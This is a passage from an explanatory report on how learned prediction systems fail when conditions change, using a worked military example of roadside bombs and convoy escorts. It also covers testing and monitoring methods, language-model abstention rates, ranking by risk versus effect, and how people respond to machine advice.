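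These averages come from five random settings per method, without tuning, which may be unfair to methods as sensitive as IRM. But IRM also did badly in *When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 version of the paper, by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues. It reached 65.5% in new domains, compared with 79.6% for Group DRO and 80.9% for a plain neural network.

The evidence that hidden confounders are the cause is less convincing. Reddy and colleagues used mutual information to estimate how much the relation between features and outcome differs between domains. Their estimate is about 2 for seven of the eight datasets, but mutual information can't exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, so those estimates are wrong. Their simulations are better evidence. When they knew that a hidden confounder had shifted, adding features that depended on it reduced the error. Giving the model information about its environment,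 such as the average and spread of the inputs, also reduced the error. In one simulation, this information corrected a slope that had the wrong sign.

If the explanation is right, developers should record more signs of the hidden causes and let the system's predictions differ between environments, instead of requiring one rule to fit them all. But Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of signs fully replaces a hidden cause. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) instead develops a stronger form of invariance for prediction with hidden confounders.

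### How severe a shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt confirmed in their own simulations that causal features give the best accuracy in a new domain only if the shift is strong. In the bomb example, the shops were right 90% of the time on average during training and the culvert 75%, so plain training produces a system that follows the shops whenever the two conflict.

The shops remain the better guide in a new district until their accuracy falls below the culverts' 75%. Suppose some villages have market days on which every shop opens regardless, and the accuracy of the shop cue drops to 80%. A system restricted to culverts would be 5 percentage points less accurate, with no benefit in return. But if attackers notice that soldiers are watching the shops and force shopkeepers to do the opposite of what they normally would, a system that relies on shops might be right on only 10% of roads, while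 one that relies on culverts would still be right on 75%.

The choice also depends on how likely the severe shift is. Suppose attackers interfere in a share p of districts, and the shops are right 10% of the time there and 90% elsewhere. Their average accuracy is then 90 − 80p percent, which falls below the culvert's 75% once p exceeds about 19%. At any lower share, someone who cares about the average should follow the shops, but someone who can't accept a district where nine answers in ten are wrong should use the culvert even if p is small.

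It may be possible to use both. If the culvert is still right 75% of the time and the two signs still err independently, how often they agree reveals the new accuracy of the shops, a:

share of roads where the signs agree = 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

In training, the signs agreed on 70% of roads. If they agree on only 30% in a new district, a is 10%, and the system should reverse how it interprets the shops. Estimating a doesn't require digging up any roads, although with 400 roads the estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points. Reddy and colleagues describe a method by Eastwood and colleagues that uses the same principle. They note that plain training remained competitive with this method on a real medical dataset, so the independence the method requires may be hard to find in practice.

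### Choosing between the approaches

Plain training on all the features is a sensible default for forecasts when the new conditions resemble some of those in the training data and poor forecasts in an occasional environment are tolerable. The developer should still look for data from places where a cue that predicts well in the training data fails. A few hundred roads from districts where attackers control the shops would teach the system more about that cue than thousands from the original two districts.

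Explicit causal structure is justified if the decision concerns the effect of an action, and the transport formula can then estimate that effect in a new population. It is also justified for forecasts if someone is likely to deliberately make the predictive cues unreliable, provided people know the main causes and have recorded them. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that represents shifts as interventions on a causal model. The planner tracks the state of the world and how likely each possible shift is, so it can plan without knowing which shift has occurred. However, someone has to supply the model, and any error in it carries over to the plans.

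Distributionally robust training suits a developer who can say which conditions the system must survive but doesn't know the causes. In its simplest form, which Group DRO uses, it replaces the average error with the worst:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ(f∘φ)

Robust training protects only against conditions that resemble those in the training set. In the two original districts, predictions based on the shops are right at least 85% of the time and those based on the culvert 75%, so robust training would rely on the shops, as plain training does. If the developer adds a district where the shops are right 60% of the time, their worst case falls below the culvert's and the system switches to the culvert. It then loses accuracy in the easier districts, which is worthwhile only if the hard district matters enough.

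Other versions guard against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. The distance has to be large enough to include the shift that occurs, but increasing it also makes the system prepare for conditions that may never arise. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) applies this idea to causal models and derives bounds that help choose the distance. These bounds can account for a limited sample size but not for what an opponent will do.

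Large pretrained models take training on broad data furthest. Their training data cover so many settings that a cue that fails in a new setting has often failed somewhere in the data too. Data quality still matters, and in the comparison of 194 image models it mattered more than model size.

As with the cyclone forecasts, a pretrained model is a good choice if the mechanism in the new conditions has appeared in its training data at a similar strength. A weapon or tactic that nobody has used before does not meet this condition. The model can still help list what might cause an attack, and people who know the region can then decide which causes to record.

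## Measuring and monitoring performance under changed conditions

A developer who has trained a system on broad data still doesn't know how well it will work in a district the data didn't cover. Someone has to estimate its performance before use and keep checking it afterwards, because the district will change too.

### Holding out whole places and periods

Developers usually make a test set by picking rows at random. In convoy records, this can put one convoy in the training set and another that took the same road on the same morning in the test set, so a system can score well by memorising roads. A stricter test keeps whole groups out of the training data. With six districts, the developer trains on five, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each district has been used as the test set. Developers can also hold out the latest months, or every image from one camera.

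The WILDS benchmark tests models under conditions that differ from those in their training data. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, identifying animals in photos from new camera traps, and recognising buildings in satellite images from later years.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, did the same for tables of records. They collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks and measured how much accuracy well-tuned boosted trees lost on the groups left out of training. Six of the tasks show the range:

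| What the system predicts | What the researchers held out | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | Some schools | 34.5 points |
| Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | A level of estimated risk | 22.6 points |
| Whether few of a college's students finish a degree | Some types of college | 11.2 points |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Some routes of admission | 5.9 points |
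| Whether someone voted for US president | A region | 2.6 points |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | A region | 1.3 points |

The losses vary too much to predict. They probably also overstate the usual loss, because the researchers kept only datasets on which good models lost accuracy.

The amount of accuracy a system loses when conditions change is a poor basis for choosing one. Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness could reduce this loss, but they also lowered accuracy in familiar conditions. A system that drops from 85% to 78% is still a better choice than one that scores 70% everywhere.

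### When familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy in new ones across their 15 tasks and 19 types of model. Miller and colleagues earlier named this pattern "accuracy on the line" because models plotted by their two scores fall close to a straight line. If the pattern holds, a buyer with no data from the new conditions can reasonably pick the model that does best in the old ones. Part of the correlation probably arises because some tasks are easier than others in both settings, and that part doesn't help a buyer choose between models for one task.

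The correlation also doesn't show how far accuracy will fall. Accuracy under familiar conditions and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under new conditions. Someone who can find out how common attacks are in a new sector may therefore be able to estimate the loss of accuracy reasonably well, although 15 tasks are a small basis for a general rule. Methods designed to correct for such changes did not remove the loss.

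The pattern reverses when models get their accuracy from a cue that later fails. In the earlier bomb example, choosing the model that is most accurate under familiar conditions means choosing the one that relies on the village shops. When attackers manipulate the shops, that model does far worse than one that relies on culverts.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, found something similar in real data. They trained models on eight large datasets, on topics such as delivery times, flight delays and bank fraud, with between 10,000 and about ten million examples. At smaller sizes, more data mostly improved performance in both familiar and new conditions. From around a million examples, on several tasks, more data kept improving performance in familiar conditions but worsened it in new ones. This happened when the researchers used data from familiar conditions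 to choose the models' settings, such as the size of a neural network and when to stop training it. Performance declined more for neural networks than for boosted trees.

When the researchers chose the settings using data from changed conditions, performance in new conditions generally held steady or improved as the training data grew. One likely reason is that the best network size kept increasing with more training data in tests on familiar data, whereas going beyond a moderate size helped little in tests on shifted data. For pretrained networks that take in a whole table at once, adding recent cases to the table improved predictions, but on some tasks the predictions still got worse as the researchers added more old data.

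A developer needs two sets of data from changed conditions, one for choosing settings and another for measuring final performance. For flight delays, Rubachev and colleagues trained on data from 2016 to 2022, chose settings using data from 2023 and measured performance on data from 2024.

### The Air Force missile test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes how an experimental US Air Force target recognition program performed when conditions changed. At first, the program had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data a sensor had collected from a slanted angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

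The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured accuracy. A typical classifier calculates confidence by comparing its scores for the labels it was trained on, without measuring whether the image resembles the training images. Comparing confidence with results exposes the problem, because 100 answers with 90% confidence should include about 10 errors, and this program would have made about 75.

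Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test couldn't show which change lowered accuracy. The account also omits how many images the Air Force used. The test is therefore better evidence that a system can remain confident when its accuracy collapses than of how much a new angle reduces accuracy.

Military Times dates this test to 2021. It also cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 on the Maven targeting system. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy was below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. An average like 60% depends on the weather during the test. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time in good weather and 30% in bad weather averages 60% when a quarter of the images come from bad weather. The same system averages 40% in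 a season when three quarters do.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, while 30 support only a claim of less than 10%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

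Systems that meet the 1% standard can still often fail this test, which requires 300 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 200 cases, for example, would pass only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need to fail only about once in 2,850 cases.

Each added condition multiplies the number of trials needed to test every combination. If a system must work in day and night, dry and wet weather, and with two sensors, two terrains and two kinds of target, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each one separately takes 32 × 300 = 9,600 trials without a failure. A tester could instead spread 300 trials evenly over all 32, with nine or ten trials each. If none failed, that would support a failure rate below 1% for an even mix of the combinations, but the system could still fail more than a quarter of the time in one of them.

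Testers can run fewer trials if they assume that no failure requires more than two conditions at once. Six well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings, so 1,800 trials would be enough. But testers could then miss a fault that appears only at night, in rain and with the older sensor.

The formula also requires independent trials. If 300 images come from ten drone flights, and the images from each flight succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten trials and an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Likewise, success in all six randomly chosen held-out districts is compatible with failure in up to 39% of all districts. All these bounds assume that future cases will resemble the trials, which an opponent has good reason to prevent.

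### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Since no test covers everything, developers also monitor systems in use. One common monitor looks for inputs that differ from the training data:

1. Convert every training case into a list of numbers, such as the features that an image classifier computes.
2. Measure how far each new case lies from the most similar training cases.
3. Set a threshold that 95% of familiar cases held back from training stay below.
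4. Send any case above the threshold to a person.

At that threshold, one ordinary case in 20 triggers a false alarm. If 10 of a day's 1,000 images are unfamiliar and the detector catches 8 of them, it flags about 58 images, and about 50 of those are false alarms. The number of flags over time is more informative than any single flag. With 400 convoys a week, about 20 flags would be normal and 40 would be a clear sign of change.

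The detector depends on the list of numbers that represents each input. If a classifier has learned to recognise military trucks by the dirt road under them, its features may contain little about shape, and the detector will then treat a new type of truck on a dirt road as familiar. A detector that examines each variable separately will pass a convoy with both an escort and a scout drone, even if the training data contain no such pair, because each is common alone. A detector may also flag a change that makes no difference to the answer, such as a fresh coat of paint.

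### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, run them all on each new case, and treat a wide spread in their answers as a warning. The answers differ more where training cases are scarce, because the data constrain the models less there and the random starting points have more influence.

But models trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcuts. Five models trained in the two original bomb districts would all rely on the shops, and would still agree in a district where that made them wrong on 90% of roads.

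Comparing models that use different evidence is a better way to monitor performance. If one model used only the shops and another used only the culverts, their predictions would differ much more often once attackers reversed what the shops indicated, although the difference alone wouldn't show which model was wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a system's past errors into a range with a guarantee. Suppose a system predicts how long convoys will take to arrive:

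1. The developer holds back 99 journeys from training and records how far the prediction was off for each.
2. The developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Say it is 40 minutes.
3. For each new convoy, the system reports its prediction plus or minus 40 minutes.

This range contains the true journey time in at least 90% of cases on average, however poor the underlying model is. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means the 99 old journeys and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

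A change in conditions breaks that assumption. If the enemy starts mining roads and every error doubles, the range stays at 40 minutes but contains the true time only about 59% of the time (assuming bell-shaped errors), and nothing in the output shows this. If only the mix of cases has changed, and someone knows how it has changed, reweighting the old journeys can restore the guarantee.

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all convoys. A system could achieve it with 95% on quiet roads and 70% on dangerous ones, if four fifths of convoys take quiet roads. The developer can prevent this by calculating a separate range for each kind of road, if there are enough recorded journeys on each.

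Adaptive versions widen the range after each miss and narrow it slightly after each success. Over a long period, their success rate returns to the intended 90% even when conditions change. But they need to receive outcomes promptly, and they respond to a change only after it has caused misses.

### When the inputs look normal

The frequencies of inputs and outcomes together have two parts:

P(input, outcome) = P(input) × P(outcome | input)

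A monitor that tracks only inputs can detect a change in the first part, but concept shift can change the second part alone. Suppose attackers acquire a weapon that defeats escorts, and the officers don't know about it yet. The same kinds of convoy still take the same roads with the same escorts, so this month's inputs look like last month's. The system computes its predictions from those inputs, so its confidence, the disagreement among its models and the width of its ranges also stay the same. Meanwhile, the share of escorted convoys that attackers hit doubles from 16.5% to 33%.

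Better monitoring of these inputs would not help, because they contain nothing unusual. Recording additional information can help. If the army also logs fragments of unfamiliar weapons or changes in intercepted radio traffic, the new records may show a change that the old ones did not. Otherwise, only outcomes can reveal the change.

### Checking predictions against outcomes

To check predictions against outcomes, the army has to store every prediction before the outcome is known, add the outcome once it is known, and compare the recent error rate with a limit set in advance. It should also decide beforehand who will suspend the system if the rate exceeds the limit.

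Suppose a system normally makes errors in 10% of cases, and the army raises an alarm when the latest 100 outcomes include 16 or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, this rule gives a false alarm 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the rule raises the alarm 87% of the time. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% about as reliably takes roughly 1,000 outcomes. Over 25 separate checks with no change in the 10% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

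With the new weapon in the example, the first 40 escorted convoys would suffer about 13 hits instead of the expected 7. Officers would probably notice, but only after the extra hits had happened. In medicine the wait can be longer, since a prediction of relapse within two years takes two years to check.

The army never observes some of the outcomes it needs to check a system's predictions. If engineers dig only where the system predicts a bomb, they will find its false alarms but not the bombs it missed, until one of those explodes. Searching a random sample of the roads classified as clear would let them estimate how many bombs the system misses. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If officers escort a convoy because the system predicted an attack, and the convoy arrives safely, the prediction may look wrong even if the convoy would have been attacked without the escort.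 To find out, the army could withhold escorts from some randomly chosen convoys, but few commanders would accept that where the threat is serious.

### How often language models guess

Unlike most classifiers, a language model can simply answer that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this when they should. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering, and defines what it calls the hallucination rate as:

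wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort.

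A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, which can only have managed this by rarely attempting questions it couldn't answer. The rate should therefore be read alongside the share of correct answers. For three of the models, the published scores are enough to work out both (figures rounded):

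| Share of all questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers but also about eight times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Argon. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct answer does. Gemini 4 Carbon is best if the two are equal, and Gemini 4 Argon is best if the harm is more than roughly four times the good.

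Ordinary tests reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, so they encourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

Rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier set of questions and aren't directly comparable with later ones. On the current set, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An organisation should repeat its own tests whenever a supplier changes the model.

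Those tests should use the organisation's own material, since this benchmark measures recall of general facts. GPT-6 Astra was the best of twelve models at deciding when to abstain on the causal questions in CausalDS, yet it guessed on half of the facts it didn't know. An evaluator could apply the deletion test described earlier to 100 questions about a convoy file and count how often the model answers anyway. If it answered 50, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that guesses half the time from one that rarely guesses.

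## From a model's output to a human decision

A system that passes tests of accuracy, causal reasoning and abstention can still make decisions worse. It may predict something other than what the decision depends on, and people may trust its output too much or too little.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by effect

Suppose an army has one escort left and two convoys waiting (the figures here are invented). A model correctly predicts that, without an escort, attackers have a 40% chance of hitting convoy A and a 20% chance of hitting convoy B. An escort does little against the buried bombs on convoy A's road, so it would cut that convoy's risk only to 36%. Convoy B faces small ambushes, and an escort would cut its risk to 8%.

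Ranking by risk sends the escort to A, which lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, while ranking by effect sends it to B, which lowers the risk by 12. Even though the model's predictions are perfect, over 100 such pairs the army would expect to lose 56 convoys if it ranked by risk, compared with 52 if it tossed a coin and 48 if it ranked by effect.

In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) found the same problem in an experiment with over 53,000 college students in New York. In 2017, text and email reminders raised the share of students who renewed their financial aid applications on time from 37% to 43%. Giving priority to students who seemed unlikely to apply worked very poorly, even though they might look like the obvious people to remind. Starting with students whose chances of applying were intermediate worked best. The colleges could have had about 75%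 of the benefit by reminding only half of the students, chosen this way.

A simple model explains most of this pattern. If a reminder multiplies every student's odds of applying by 1.3, it raises a 50% chance to 56.5%, but a 5% chance to only 6.4%. In the experiment, ranking students with this kind of model worked substantially better than using a causal forest, whose estimates were noisy.

Ranking by risk is good enough when the people or convoys at higher risk also benefit more. In the 400 convoy records, escorts halve the risk on both kinds of road, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit both put the dangerous roads first. High risk also leaves more room for benefit, as *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) notes. If attackers would hit only 2 convoys in 100 without escorts, escorts can save at most 2.

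Risk is also easier to estimate than an effect. Suppose the army tested escorts on convoys like A and B, with 50 escorted and 50 unescorted convoys of each kind. The trial would rank the two effects in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. So when risks and effects have the same order, a precise ranking by risk can be more accurate than a noisy ranking by effect.

Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, compared two models for choosing which users to advertise to. They used data on nearly 14 million internet users, 85% of whom, chosen at random, had seen an advertisement. One model estimated the advertisement's effect on each user. The other predicted only who would buy without seeing it. At any given cost, choosing users with the second model produced at least as many purchases as choosing them with the first.

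*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated effect in five randomised trials, including ones of job training, acupuncture and smaller school classes. Ranking by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, though the difference was within the margin of error in every trial. Ranking by estimated effect clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of class sizes. When the researchers gave the model outcome data that nobody would have in advance, ranking by effect did best in all five. The usual obstacle is therefore too little data to tell who benefits most.

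An organisation may also choose to help those at highest risk even if others would benefit more. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) accept this as a legitimate aim but say the organisation should state and debate it openly.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can look accurate even when acting on its predictions causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,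 so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

The table adds invented figures, with equal numbers of patients in each group. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | All patients | AUC |
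|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

Ten more of every 100 patients die within six months, and the model's score improves because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse.

A helpful model, by contrast, can score worse once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose half of the patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10% risk. Doctors give the first half a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The AUC then falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are closer together. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

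Comparing predicted with actual rates shows that something changed, but not whether the change was good. The cancer model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% now survive, and the heart model predicts a 30% risk when the actual rate is 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted rates are correct both before and after doctors start using it, any treatments it changed made no difference to the outcome.

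Hospitals therefore have to monitor patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Their proofs use no patient data and cover only simple cases, in which the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one. The proofs show that accurate models can do harm, but not how often this happens.

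The next model learns from records shaped by the first model's predictions. After the change, the hospital's new files contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. A model trained on those files would predict 20% survival for this group, which would seem to confirm that treating them is pointless. No adjustment could recover the benefit of radiotherapy from the new files, because nobody in the group received it.

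Ordinary human decisions create similar patterns in records. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that prediction models commonly give blood pressure drugs the opposite sign to their causal effect. Doctors prescribe the drugs to people with high blood pressure, so the drugs look harmful for the same reason that escorts did in the pooled convoy records.

Records can also reflect the effects of a policy that no longer exists. Liu and colleagues describe "zombie predictions" in American courts, where models that do not account for recent reforms can overestimate the risk that defendants pose. Developers can reduce the problem by predicting the outcome under a stated action, such as the chance of a hit without an escort, but this requires the same kind of data and assumptions as any other causal estimate.

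### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In the opposite case, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

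Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. People had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then saw advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

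Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people over-trust it. But these figures measure how much the advice influenced people. They don't measure how often it misled them, because they combine right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, wrong AI advice changed an estimated 18.2% of the public's answers and 8.3% of the cadets'. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.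 The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups took part three years apart and may have differed in other ways.

The evidence on distrust is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure seems to include cases in which people kept their first answer because it already agreed with the advice, so the true rate of unwarranted distrust could be very different.

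Experts can be much more vulnerable than these cadets. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

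Studies with language models have found that people sometimes fail to use good advice, as well as that bad advice can do harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so access to a model that outscored them barely helped. That model is now old, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which a language model modestly improved doctors' performance.

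The benefit of a model's advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. Advice may also make people less willing to abstain from answering. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

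### Catching errors when conditions change

A human check matters most when conditions change and a previously accurate system starts to fail. Experiments that test this directly are hard to find. The mammogram study comes close, because the suggestions shown to radiologists were all correct in the first 10 cases but wrong in 30% of the rest. Even the most experienced radiologists did badly when the suggestion was wrong.

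Long periods of accuracy can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system had been constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and a watchful operator catches 80% of the errors, leaving errors in 2% of cases. A better version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the operator relaxes and catches just 20% of the errors, leaving 1.6%. If conditions change and the new version is wrong in 10% of cases, the relaxed operator would miss errors in 8% of cases, four times the 2% left with the old version.

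An operator who relies on the same cue as the system won't catch its errors. Soldiers who believe that closed shops mean a bomb will agree with a system that has learned the same thing. Someone who knows that attackers are threatening the shopkeepers could catch the mistake.

Confidence scores help little in this situation because they can stay high while accuracy falls sharply, as in the Air Force test. People may also rely too much on a system's past testing. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

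Explanations can make over-reliance worse. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that a road is dangerous "because the shops are closed" gives a local person something to check, but a fluent page about enemy intentions may sound convincing without doing so. In an experiment on a simpler task, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

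*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a machine if they answer before seeing its advice. Answering first doesn't remove the problem, because people in the aircraft experiments did so and some still switched to wrong answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. Time pressure didn't make them abandon right judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

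Answering before seeing the machine's advice is still worth the time for important decisions, because it leaves a record of what the person thought. An organisation can later compare that answer, the advice and the final decision with the outcome, and see whether people change their minds in the right cases.

### Assessing the person and the machine together

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that armies should assess the whole human-machine system, not only the model's reliability. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a good standard for a system that identifies vehicles, because people can check its answers and retrain it. Reliability works less well as a standard for plans and predictions of enemy intent, because a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a false correlation.

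Pfaff proposes measuring the "fit" between the whole system and its environment. Evaluators would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations, and whether they revise those explanations as events unfold. In one of Pfaff's examples, a model flags an unusual formation of armoured vehicles. Soldiers suggest that it may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, then look for signals that would support either idea.

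Simple arithmetic supports assessing the person and the machine together. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of yes-or-no cases, and an operator catches a share c of its errors but also overrules a share f of its right answers:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an operator catches half of a system's errors but overrules 5% of its right answers, adding the operator helps only when the system is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. If the system alone is wrong in 2% of cases, the operator raises the error rate to 5.9%. If it is wrong in 25% of cases, the same operator lowers the rate to about 16%. A test of the system alone therefore can't show whether human review improves decisions.

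The formula also supports testing the model's reliability first, because even with this operator, the worse system leads to nearly three times as many errors as the better one. Testing a model alone costs less than testing it with trained staff, and it shows whether a failure came from the model or from the people using it.

Pfaff also endorses the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is true only if attention falls faster than reliability rises. In the earlier example of the relaxed operator, the better version still let through fewer errors until conditions changed. The argument is therefore a good reason to test people together with the system under changed conditions, though it gives little reason to prefer an unreliable model.

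Measures of fit also have a weakness, because a plausible and coherent explanation can be wrong, and language models are good at producing such explanations. Reliability can be measured for forecasts as well as for vehicle identification. Nobody can check a single forecast of a 70% chance of attack, but an analyst can check whether attacks follow about 70 of 100 such forecasts. Pfaff's objection is stronger for plans, because nobody sees what the rejected plan would have achieved. In the longer monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff says that the framework complements approaches based on reliability, which is easier to defend than saying that it replaces them.

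An evaluator should first test each model on its own and reject those that fail, then randomly assign staffs to work with or without the system and compare their results. The cases should include some in which changed conditions make the system wrong and some in which its advice is surprising but right. If staffs get 70% of cases right without the system and 80% with it, a trial needs about 290 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Plans have no single right answer, so an opposing team could play against each plan in an exercise without knowing which staffs had used the system.

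## Which military decisions a learned system can support

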